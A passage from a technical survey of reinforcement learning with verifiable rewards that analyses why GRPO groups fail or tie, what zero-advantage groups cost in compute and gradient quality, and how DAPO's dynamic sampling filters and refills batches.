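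| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-Gym | 8 | 38.4% zero-advantage |

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range and proposes another method for using tied groups, RL-ZVP. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder DAPO-Math-17k, between 30 and 99 per cent of the prompts in a batch had zero advantage. These include both prompts where every response failed and prompts where every response succeeded. According to Le and colleagues, ties are most common early in training, when the model often fails every attempt, and near the end, when it solves many prompts every time.

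As a model improves, all-fail groups become rarer and all-pass groups more common, which could explain why the rate falls in one row of the table and rises in another. The rising total in *EP-GRPO* is therefore not evidence that the model was failing more often. To show which is happening, a training log has to count all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

Even with a separate count of all-fail groups, you can't tell how hard the individual prompts are. If every prompt had a pass rate of 5 per cent, 44 per cent of groups of 16 would contain no correct response, which is close to the early figure from Feng and colleagues. You would get the same figure if 44 per cent of the prompts were impossible and the model usually solved the rest. Within a few epochs, nearly every prompt in the first case would produce a mixed group, while the impossible prompts in the second case never would.

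Prompt selection also affects the rate of zero-advantage groups. Tasks that the model had failed in eight preliminary attempts made up 54 per cent of those available to Zhang and colleagues, who limited them to 15 per cent of the training set. Without that limit, their rate would have been much higher. The figures from Nie and colleagues cover 800 groups from a single run with an unusually tight limit on response length.

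### Why a prompt keeps failing

A group can fail because the prompt is hard for the model, the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects correct answers, or a length limit cuts the responses off. The rewards are all zero in every case, so finding the cause requires reading the responses.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that fail for many consecutive steps and then abruptly become solved. The pass rate may change more gradually than the rewards suggest. If training on other prompts raises a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01, 92 per cent of its groups of eight responses still fail completely. Once the pass rate reaches 0.25, 90 per cent of groups contain a success. The rewards therefore barely reflect early progress, and they can't be used to tell which failing prompts are close to a first success.

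If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier marks correct responses as failures. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong labels by whether the model can produce the wrong answer itself. If the model can't, every response fails and the prompt has no reward-driven effect on training, however good the model becomes. If it sometimes can, the group is mixed and the update reinforces the wrong answer, which is more harmful than an all-fail group.

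A correct answer can also fail because the verifier doesn't recognize its form. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses to Big-Math-RL-Verified, a mathematics dataset, and found that 38.5 per cent of those a rule-based verifier had marked wrong were correct. The main cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Because this percentage is calculated only from rejected responses, it doesn't give the chance that the verifier rejects a correct one.

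Responses to one prompt tend to have answers of the same form, such as a fraction or an interval, so a verifier that can't parse that form may reject them all, even if they are correct. If such errors were independent, the verifier would usually accept at least one of several correct responses, and the group would be mixed. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group, which means eight responses give only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between prompts, which Xin's analysis doesn't separate out.

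Xin's data also suggest that strict matching isn't the main reason for ties. With a verifier that required an exact match, 67.0 per cent of groups had zero advantage, only about two points more than with the most flexible verifier. However, all four verifiers were rule-based, so comparing them can't reveal mistakes they share.

The strongest evidence that faulty labels cause persistent failure comes from coding, where tests can reject correct programs. In SWE-Gym, a model receives a software project and an issue report, and hidden tests from the original fix determine its reward. Some tests require details missing from the report, such as the name of a private function. Zhang and colleagues used two families of language models to look for such tests, and counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix when they ran it. Of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B failed in all eight attempts,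 74 per cent had a faulty test, compared with 20 per cent of the tasks it sometimes solved.

The language models also judged whether each alternative fix was a reasonable reading of the report, so the exact percentages depend on those judgments. Human labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast, 61 per cent against 21. Repairing the tasks gave more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the report, the model averaged 2.1 more successes out of eight, while repeat measurements of unchanged tasks showed no rise. Adding a single sentence raised one task from no successes to seven. Only some faulty tasks could be repaired this way, so the average may not apply to the rest.

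Faulty tests did little direct harm in tasks the model never solved, because those tasks almost never produced a gradient. But a fifth of the groups that did produce a gradient came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and in those groups the update favored whichever fixes happened to match the hidden requirement. Training on audited tasks raised scores on two coding benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original tasks. Replacing only the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. A pass rate of zero is therefore a useful warning sign of a bad label, but removing the prompts that the model never solves leaves many bad labels in place.

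A response that reaches the token limit before giving its answer fails even if its reasoning was sound. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off around 40 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses at the start of training. Overall accuracy then rose, but accuracy among complete responses fell sharply during the first 100 steps. The early improvement must therefore have come from more responses finishing within the limit.

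Truncation may also account for many of the failures that Nie and colleagues recorded, since they limited training responses to 256 tokens. Before training, the model scored 25.5 per cent on GSM8K in their main evaluation, but 81.4 per cent on a sample of 200 questions in a separate evaluation that allowed 512 tokens. The evaluations also differed in how they sampled responses, and the main one extracted the answer from the text after a fixed marker, so formatting could explain part of the gap. But the higher score shows that most of these problems were within the model's ability, so the high all-fail rate in that run is poor evidence of how often a model is given problems it can't solve.

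A longer limit on response length doesn't always change which prompts look hard. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit in their evaluation from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the share of truncated responses fell from 9.6 to 3.2 per cent. The set of hard prompts changed no more than when they repeated the evaluation without changing the limit. With a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the shorter limit was a serious problem. The verifier could find no answer in 79 per cent of responses, and two-thirds of the prompts counted as hard.

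### How reliable difficulty labels are

Even with a correct verifier and enough tokens, a small sample of responses gives an unreliable label of a prompt's difficulty. Chakma and colleagues called a prompt hard if its observed pass rate was 10 per cent or less. They compared the hard prompts from two evaluations of the same model using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of prompts hard in both evaluations divided by the number hard in at least one. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no prompt in common.

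| Responses per prompt | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

With eight responses, even one success gives a prompt a pass rate of 12.5 per cent, so it counts as hard only if all eight fail. The first row therefore shows how much the sets of all-fail prompts from two rounds overlap. Of the prompts that fail completely in at least one round, about 63 per cent fail completely in both. The rest mostly have low but not negligible pass rates. For example, a prompt with a pass rate of 20 per cent fails all eight attempts 17 per cent of the time.

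The predictions come from a binomial model combined with an estimate of how pass rates vary across the dataset. Chakma and colleagues fixed two of them before collecting the data to test them. The model predicted an agreement of 0.81 at 40 responses and 0.84 at 64, and the measured values were 0.85 and 0.87. The two largest budgets in the table are less certain because they exceed the 128 responses per prompt used to fit the model. All the numbers depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so another language model or dataset would need a different budget.

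Random sampling also explains most of the disagreement between training runs about which prompts are hard. With 32 responses per prompt, two evaluations of the same trained model agreed at only 0.80, and evaluations of separately trained models agreed at 0.75. The second figure alone would therefore exaggerate how much the hard prompts differ between runs.

Combining all the responses from one model into a single estimate works better than requiring a prompt to look hard several times. With 128 responses per prompt, one combined estimate gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting the same number into four blocks of 32 and keeping only the prompts that counted as hard in every block gave 0.79. The stricter rule mainly drops prompts near the threshold, which can fall on either side of it by chance.

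An unreliable label doesn't necessarily make training worse. Chakma and colleagues compared two rules for removing prompts. One discarded about 5 per cent of the usable training signal and the other about 28 per cent, but final accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so it doesn't show that the rules are equally good.

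### Slow learning without complete starvation

Training doesn't seem to improve the model's performance on some prompts, even after it has solved them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) calls such prompts unlearnable. Neither changing the number of correct responses per batch nor removing clipping or the KL penalty helped. These prompts' gradients were also less similar to those of the other training prompts. The paper concludes that the cause is probably a flaw in how the model represents these problems, not a shortage of correct responses.

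When Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment, the "unlearnable" prompts improved, but slowly. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for prompts that the original study called learnable and 0.380 for easy ones. The 95 per cent interval for the "unlearnable" prompts, 0.026 to 0.059, excludes zero.

Sample size also partly explains the difference in gradients. Hard prompts yield fewer correct responses, so the average gradient over those responses is noisier and less similar to any other gradient. Gradients from easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as gradients from slow prompts were. When each prompt had the same number of correct responses, the ratio fell to 1.5. However, this matching excluded more than half of the slow prompts, and those that remained were the easier ones.

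All-fail groups do not seem to fully explain the slow learning. A prompt contributes to an update only when its group is mixed, and the slow prompts did contribute less often, in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But they had about two-thirds as many updates as the learnable prompts and only a little over a third of the improvement. All 156 slow prompts in this analysis contributed to an update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 had at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly.

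A shortage of updates therefore can't be the whole explanation for these prompts. The correct responses may have contained poor reasoning and so taught the model little, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this because they hadn't saved the text of the training responses. The definition of "unlearnable" excludes prompts that never earned a reward in training, and a complete lack of updates could still explain the failures on those.

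## What failed groups cost, and whether they skew training

Failed groups waste computation, often a lot of it, because the model generates responses that never change it. They can also skew training if learning nothing from those responses turns the average update away from the direction that would raise the pass rate. The average update mostly keeps the right direction, but failed groups still affect training through the noise in each step, the other terms in the loss and the balance between tasks.

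### What one step generates

A training step with 512 prompts and 16 responses to each produces 8,192 responses. If 45 per cent of the groups fail, about the rate that Feng and colleagues measured early in training, 230 prompts get only wrong answers. The model still generates 3,680 responses to those prompts, and the verifier checks every one. The reward-driven update comes from the other 282 groups, minus any in which every response is correct.

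*Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that unless a trainer filters out zero-advantage groups, it also runs the full gradient computation on them, even though the result is zero.

*EP-GRPO* reports that 9,922 of the 16,882 logged steps in one run had zero advantage, and that together these used more than 46 million tokens. That is about 4,600 tokens per step, or 580 per response in groups of eight, so each logged step probably covers a single group. The total includes all-pass groups, which waste as much computation as all-fail ones.

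### Generation's share of the time

The time a failed group wastes depends on how much of each training step is spent generating responses rather than updating the model. Le and colleagues found that generation took about half of each step in their preliminary runs. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that it took at least half for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that generation time was roughly proportional to the number of responses once the batch was large enough.

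*ARISE* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model with groups of eight. In a 51.2-second training step, generation took 38.2 seconds, computing rewards took 0.4 seconds, and computing advantages and updating the model took 12.6 seconds. Generation therefore took 75 per cent of the time, and computing rewards less than 1 per cent.

Long responses raise generation's share of the training step further. *History Rhymes* (2025), a study of training systems, measured 91 per cent for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 per cent with limits of 32,000 or above. For an agent doing household tasks, *Selective Rollout* puts the share at about 95 per cent, since eight attempts of up to 30 turns each can require 240 calls to the model. Spreading generation over many processors lowers the share. *Spend Your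 Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) used 64 GPUs to train a 14-billion-parameter model, and notes that generation would take a larger fraction of the step with fewer GPUs.

These shares also determine how much time a trainer can save by dropping failed groups after generation. Suppose half the groups in the *ARISE* example fail and all responses are equally long. Without filtering, the failed groups use half the step, or 25.6 seconds. Dropping them before the update saves at most 6.3 of those seconds, because generation and verification have already used the other 19.3.

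Some of the computation used on failed groups is unavoidable. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5 per cent, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will fail, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, so finding the successful groups means generating the failed ones too. Avoiding this computation requires predicting the failure before the model generates the responses.

### Whether failed responses are longer

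A failed group uses more than its share of compute if wrong answers are longer than right ones. *R²PO* (2026) compared their lengths on 100 GSM8K questions. After early GRPO training, incorrect answers averaged 295 tokens and correct ones 212. Most of this gap existed before training, when the averages were 281 and 212. Harder questions tend to need longer answers and to produce more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong answers to a given question are longer than right ones.

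The longest failures are truncated responses, which use as many tokens as the trainer allows. *PAEC* (2026) set the limit at 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of responses hit that limit at the start of training, but the share soon fell to a low level.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a case that took more compute, in which a model that could run code failed all eight attempts in a group. Four of the responses reached the 8,192-token limit without running any code, using 32,768 tokens in total. *History Rhymes* notes that long responses also leave processors idle, because the update can't begin until the longest response is complete.

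None of these measurements compares response lengths in all-fail and mixed groups. Failed groups plausibly use more than their share of tokens, but how much more is unknown.

### Runs that earn almost no reward

In the worst case, an entire run is wasted. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model, so every group failed and the updates had no reward signal. Even with only one group of eight responses per step, that would be 1,248 failures in a row. By the 95 per cent bound used earlier, the pass rate would then be at most about 0.24 per cent.

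Verma got the setup to learn by starting with an easier task. The book also advises checking before training that some early groups are mixed, and deciding in advance when to stop a run that earns no reward. A low token limit can also keep the reward flat, even when the task isn't too hard. In Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3 per cent were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

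A run can be learning even when its log is mostly zeros. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70 per cent of steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the mean reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was improving.

Whole steps can fail this often only if each contains few prompts. Even if each prompt in a batch of 512 had a 99 per cent chance of producing an all-fail group, every group would fail in only 0.6 per cent of steps. A failure rate that would be obvious with small batches therefore goes unnoticed with large ones, unless the trainer logs the number of failed groups.

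### The average update

The version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean reward does not neglect hard prompts in its average update, even though it learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled responses fail. Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ be the log-probability gradient of response $i$, and let each reward $r_i$ be 0 or 1. The prompt's pass rate $p$ then rises fastest in the direction $\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]$.

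As shown earlier, subtracting the group mean $\bar{r}$ gives the same advantage as the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, apart from a constant factor:

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)(r_i - b_i)$$

Since $b_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar{r})\,s_i\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\nabla p$$

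This average covers every group the model could sample, and all-fail groups enter it as zeros. Larger updates from mixed groups offset those zeros. With a pass rate of 0.05 and groups of eight, only 34 per cent of groups are mixed, but their average update is 2.6 times $\nabla p$. Multiplying the two gives $0.875\,\nabla p$, which matches the formula. The factor of 0.875 is the same for every prompt, so zero-advantage groups add variance but don't bias the update, which still points toward a higher average pass rate when averaged over the dataset.

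Hard prompts do have little influence on this average, but that comes from the objective. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average log-probability gradients over all the correct and all the incorrect responses the model could give. The overall average is zero, so $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_- = 0$, and $\nabla p = p\mu_+$. Combining these gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

If the contrast between correct and incorrect responses is the same, a prompt with a 1 per cent pass rate has a gradient about 25 times smaller than one with a 50 per cent pass rate. This would be true even if the trainer could compute the gradient exactly, with no sampling and therefore no failed groups.

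### What division by the standard deviation changes

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and this does alter the balance between prompts. The update for a group is then $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, by Bay and Yearick's identity. For any number of successes between 1 and $G-1$, the expected value of the difference in brackets is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Replacing that with $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$ gives

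$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

where zero-advantage groups count as $\sigma = 0$. The expected update for each prompt still points along its own $\nabla p$, but the multiplier now depends on the pass rate.

When $p$ is small, nearly every mixed group has exactly one success. Such a group occurs with probability of about $Gp$, and its rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. So $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, and the multiplier approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for groups of 8 and 3.87 for groups of 16.

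Nie and colleagues published one value to check this against, a multiplier of 1.425 for a pass rate of about 0.25 and groups of four. The formula above gives 1.645, using the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. The sample version divides by $G-1$, which makes the standard deviation $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.155$ times as large for a group of four. Using it reduces the multiplier to 1.645/1.155, or 1.425, which matches the published value. For a fixed group size, this choice rescales every prompt equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them.

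The multipliers at other pass rates, with the population version, are:

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that all fail | Mean subtraction only, $G=8$ | GRPO, $G=8$ | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.875 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more weight than the plain objective does, even though most of their groups fail. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 1 per cent gets 1.4 times the multiplier of a prompt with a pass rate of 50 per cent. It would get five times as much with very large groups, which almost never tie, so failed groups limit the extra weight that hard prompts receive.

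Bay and Yearick estimated how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the weight of very easy and very hard problems. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured from 64 responses by Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with a pass rate below 10 or above 90 per cent would supply 24.7 per cent of the total update in GRPO, compared with 13.9 per cent without the division. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0 and 14.3 per cent. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 without the division.

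That simulation gave each prompt its own parameter, so learning on one prompt couldn't help or hurt another, and every prompt was solvable. Its results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how much a language model would gain on hard problems. The derivation also applies only to the first update on a fresh batch, without clipping, the KL term or division by response length.

### Fewer useful prompts in each batch

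An update that is correct on average can still be inaccurate in any one step. Only mixed groups carry a reward signal, so the number of mixed groups in a batch is its effective batch size. If 60 per cent of 512 groups tie, the effective batch size is about 205. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent items, so the noise relative to the signal is about 1.6 times what it would be with all 512 groups mixed. In a batch of only eight prompts, the same tie rate leaves about three mixed groups on average, and sometimes none.

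The training runs by Nie and colleagues may show what happens when the effective batch size is tiny. With groups of four, they logged 800 groups over 200 steps, or four per step, and 69 per cent of the groups tied. An average step therefore had 1.2 mixed groups, and if ties were independent, 23 per cent of steps would have had none. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 25.5 to 28.4 per cent, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7 per cent.

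The average update doesn't seem to explain so large a jump. At a pass rate of 0.25, doubling the group size raises the multiplier by only about a third, from 1.43 to 1.90 with the sample standard deviation. A shortage of mixed groups is a better explanation, and the one Nie and colleagues favor. But the larger groups also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from in the same number of steps. With such a tight limit on response length, much of the gain could have come from learning to finish in time. Nie and colleagues measured tie rates and final accuracy but not gradient noise, so the link between tie rates and accuracy remains an inference.

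If tied groups skewed training, replacing them with mixed groups should help even when the total number of responses stays the same. Le and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy across six benchmarks was 31.1 per cent with the tied groups left in and 30.6 per cent with them replaced. This is only a rough test, because the run that replaced tied groups also made fewer updates.

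### The size of the step

Zero-advantage groups can also shrink the update. The objective in Le and colleagues averages over all prompts, and a tied group contributes zero to that average. If 60 per cent of groups tie, the average gradient is 40 per cent of the average over the mixed groups. Some trainers instead average over all the tokens in a batch, so the length of the failed responses also matters. If the tied responses in this example were twice as long as the others, the mixed groups would hold a quarter of the tokens, and the gradient would be 25 per cent of the average over the mixed groups' tokens.

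This shrinkage affects all the mixed groups in a batch equally, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam undo part of it. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient shrinks to 40 per cent of its former size, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the step hardly changes.

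Adam compensates less when whole steps have no gradient. Suppose only a fraction $f$ of steps has a gradient, always of the same size and direction. The average gradient is then proportional to $f$, and the square root of the average square is proportional to $\sqrt{f}$. Adam divides the first by the second, so its typical step is $\sqrt{f}$ times full size. In Verma's 32-billion-parameter run, about 30 per cent of steps had a nonzero loss. At that rate, Adam's steps would average 55 per cent of full size, against 30 per cent for an optimizer that applied the gradient directly. But Adam can't remove the extra noise, because it rescales signal and noise together. These effects follow from the formulas, and none of the studies discussed here measured them separately.

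The KL term is harder to offset because it acts on every response, while the reward term acts only on mixed groups. If 60 per cent of groups are tied, the KL penalty is effectively 2.5 times as strong relative to the reward as in a fully mixed batch, assuming its gradient is similar for all prompts. Adam preserves this ratio because it rescales the combined gradient. A high failure rate should therefore keep the model closer to the reference policy, as a larger KL coefficient would.

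A growing share of groups tied during the *EP-GRPO* run. The paper describes these as steps that only the KL term guides, but it doesn't measure how much they changed the final model. The effect can't occur if the KL coefficient is zero. If it is nonzero, the loss can keep changing while the model learns nothing from rewards, so a changing loss is not evidence of progress.

### Tasks that fail at different rates

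Failed groups skew training most when one model trains on several kinds of task. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), logic puzzles (Zebra) and pattern-transformation problems (ARC). ARC groups tied much more often than Zebra groups, so ARC's share of the mixed groups fell below its intended share of training, and its accuracy lagged.

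Suppose two tasks each supply half the prompts, but 80 per cent of groups tie on the first and 40 per cent on the second. The first task then supplies only a quarter of the mixed groups. Ramesh and colleagues argue that this skews training toward the task with fewer ties. They add that discarding tied groups and refilling the batch doesn't restore the intended shares.

The measured imbalance in the number of useful prompts does not in itself mean that the gradient is biased. With mean subtraction alone, each task's expected contribution is proportional to the gradient of its own average pass rate, because rarer mixed groups have larger updates. Refilling the batch multiplies every task's contribution by the same factor on average. So an unequal number of mixed groups is not in itself an error if the aim is to raise the average pass rate over all prompts. However, the harder task gets a noisier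 update, and that task falls short if the aim is equal progress on every task.

Ramesh and colleagues have that second aim. Their method, MT-GRPO, gives more weight to tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. It then sets a target number of mixed groups for each task and draws prompts until it meets the targets or uses up a fixed budget. To save time, it samples more heavily from tasks with many ties, so a task on which 80 per cent of groups tie gets up to five times as many draws, subject to a cap.

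The task weights depend on rewards because the GRPO loss doesn't show which tasks need more training. The loss is close to zero both when the model fails every attempt and when it solves every one, so a method that gave more weight to tasks with a high loss would give little weight to either kind of task.

In the experiments, MT-GRPO raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO and by about 6 points over *DAPO*. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, ARC and science questions, it led *DAPO* by 12.6 points and reached *DAPO*'s final worst-task accuracy of 25 per cent in 5.5 hours, while *DAPO* took 13.3.

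MT-GRPO's lead over *DAPO* is more informative than its lead over GRPO, because *DAPO* already discards tied groups. So removing ties was not enough to balance the tasks. But MT-GRPO changes both the task weights and the makeup of the batch, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from correcting for ties and how much from favoring weak tasks. In a nine-task version of the experiment, the settings that most helped the worst task also lowered average accuracy.

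## Dynamic sampling: discarding failed groups and drawing more

In dynamic sampling, the trainer discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. *DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) introduced the method in March 2025. A full batch makes each update less noisy, but the trainer still has to generate the responses it discards. If the model fails most of its prompts, discarded responses can take up nearly all the compute used for generation.

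### The procedure

A full batch in the *DAPO* runs holds 512 groups of 16 responses. The trainer fills and uses it as follows:

1. It draws a set of prompts and samples 16 responses to each from the current model.
2. The verifier scores every response.
3. The trainer counts the correct responses in each group and stores the group only if the count is between 1 and 15.
4. If it has stored fewer than 512 groups, it returns to step 1 without changing the model.
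5. Once it has 512 groups, it computes the advantages and makes 16 updates, each on 512 of the 8,192 responses.

The model is not updated until the batch is full, so all 512 groups come from the same policy, however many rounds of generation they took.

The filter in step 3 checks only correctness, so it removes groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct, even when their length penalties differ. The penalty therefore never acts on a group that the model solves completely.

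The paper's argument for the filter starts with prompts that the model always solves. As training went on, a growing share of prompts had 16 correct responses out of 16, which left fewer groups with a gradient in each batch. Little is lost by discarding these prompts, but the filter also discards groups in which every response fails, and this leaves the model no better at those prompts.

### What a full batch costs

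If a share $m$ of groups is mixed, the trainer has to generate $1/m$ groups on average for each one it keeps. If 70 per cent of groups are tied, it has to generate about 27,300 responses to keep 8,192, and it discards the other 19,100 or so.

| Zero-advantage groups | Prompts drawn for 512 mixed groups | Responses generated | Multiple of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 731 | 11,703 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 16,384 | 2 |
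| 70% | 1,707 | 27,307 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5,120 | 81,920 | 10 |
| 98% | 25,600 | 409,600 | 50 |

These averages assume that the trainer stops as soon as the batch is full. A trainer that draws 512 prompts per round usually overshoots. At 70 per cent ties, each round yields about 154 mixed groups, so filling the batch takes four rounds, or 32,768 responses, with about 102 mixed groups left over.

In *Confucius3-Math*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of waste. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found themselves generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples for each batch. The filter removed some of the extra groups, but many of the rest were usable and didn't fit in the batch.

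Refilling doesn't change how many responses the trainer must generate to find a mixed group. At 70 per cent ties, it generates about 53 responses for every mixed group of 16. The filter saves only the update computation on tied groups. In the *ARISE* timings given earlier, generation and scoring took 38.6 seconds of a 51.2-second step. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of responses, a refilled step would take about 141 seconds and use 3.3 times as many mixed groups, so the time per mixed group would fall by 17 per cent.

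*DAPO* argues that the extra generation need not add much time. If the trainer waits for every response before updating, the longest responses determine how long generation takes, and processors that finish early can work on more prompts. The paper reports that filtering had no significant effect on total training time, and that the model reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps.

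That argument depends on having spare capacity and on generating responses to the extra prompts at the same time as the others. In the published algorithm, the trainer checks whether the batch is full only after each round, so over four rounds it would wait four times for the longest response to finish. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the overhead as steep, because the trainer can identify a failed group only after generating it.

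If nearly every group fails, the trainer may never fill the batch. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes this problem in training a safety classifier, where a wrong label or a formatting error could reduce the whole reward to zero. The filter repeatedly rejected entire batches until the run reached its generation limit and ended early. The paper says that GRPO handled the same rewards robustly, but GRPO wouldn't have learned from those groups either, only moved on to the next batch. The DAPO variant still reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of up to 0.824 on five test sets.

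A trainer can avoid this problem by dropping tied groups without replacing them. The number of responses generated is then fixed, but the batch size varies. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), each iteration generated 1,152 responses in groups of four. At the last logged iteration, the filter kept 432 of them in one run and 240 in another. Refilling those batches to 1,152 at the same rates would have required generating about 2.7 and 4.8 times as many responses. The paper also calls this variant DAPO, so results reported under that name don't always come from runs that refill the batch.

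### The average update after refilling

Filtering and refilling make the average update larger without changing its direction. Let $g$ be the update from one group, averaged over the prompts in the dataset and the responses the model could give. Tied groups contribute zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = m\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

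The left side of the second equation is the average update from a refilled batch. When 30 per cent of groups are mixed, this average is 3.3 times the ordinary GRPO update.

Refilling doesn't change the balance between prompts either. Suppose prompt $x$ produces a mixed group with probability $m_x$. Its share of the refilled batch is proportional to $m_x$, but its average update when mixed is $\mathbb{E}[g_x]/m_x$. The factors of $m_x$ cancel, so refilling multiplies every prompt's expected contribution by the same $1/m$. A hard prompt appears in fewer refilled batches than an easier one, but the groups that the filter removes were already contributing nothing.

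The benefit is less noise relative to the signal. Take one coordinate of the update, and let it have mean $a$ and variance $v$ among mixed groups. For a batch of $N$ groups, the averages have these properties:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | $ma$ | $\big(mv + m(1-m)a^2\big)/N$ |
| After refilling | $a$ | $v/N$ |

The variance of the update usually rises, because the update is larger. But the squared mean rises by a factor of $1/m^2$, so the variance relative to the squared mean falls to at most $m$ times its previous value. When 70 per cent of groups are tied, $m = 0.3$, and the standard deviation relative to the mean is at most 55 per cent of what it was.

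A larger batch would have nearly the same effect as dynamic sampling. If ordinary GRPO draws 1,707 prompts for one update, about 512 of the groups are mixed. GRPO adds up the same 512 contributions but divides by 1,707 instead of 512, so the gradient has the same direction and a smaller size. An optimizer such as Adam removes most of the difference in size. Dynamic sampling is therefore close to GRPO with a batch that grows as ties become more common. None of the experiments described below compares the two methods at the same total number of responses per update, a comparison that would show whether the filter adds anything else.

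### Where the calculation breaks down

The result holds only if the discarded groups contribute exactly zero gradient. With a length penalty, a correctness filter removes some groups that would have produced a gradient, so the average update changes direction. The same happens with a KL term or an entropy bonus, because either would have acted on the tied groups that the filter removes.

The filter is sometimes used to remove the KL and entropy terms from tied groups. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. On hard problems, an entropy bonus can make the model's output steadily more random while few groups provide a reward signal to counteract it. Excluding zero-advantage prompts from these terms reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. The paper's final recipe drops both terms for hard problems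 and keeps them for easy ones.

With token-level averaging, the multiplier is the inverse of the mixed groups' share of tokens rather than of groups. If 70 per cent of groups tie and their responses are twice as long as the rest, the multiplier is 5.7 instead of 3.3. It is the same for everything within a batch but varies between batches with response length, so the average update over many batches can point in a slightly different direction.

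Making several updates on one batch causes a larger departure from the calculation. The first update uses the policy that generated the responses, and the calculation describes it well. After that, the filtered and unfiltered models differ because they have taken different steps. Larger steps also move more token probabilities past the clipping limit, which removes those tokens from later updates. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, so the calculation strictly covers only the first.

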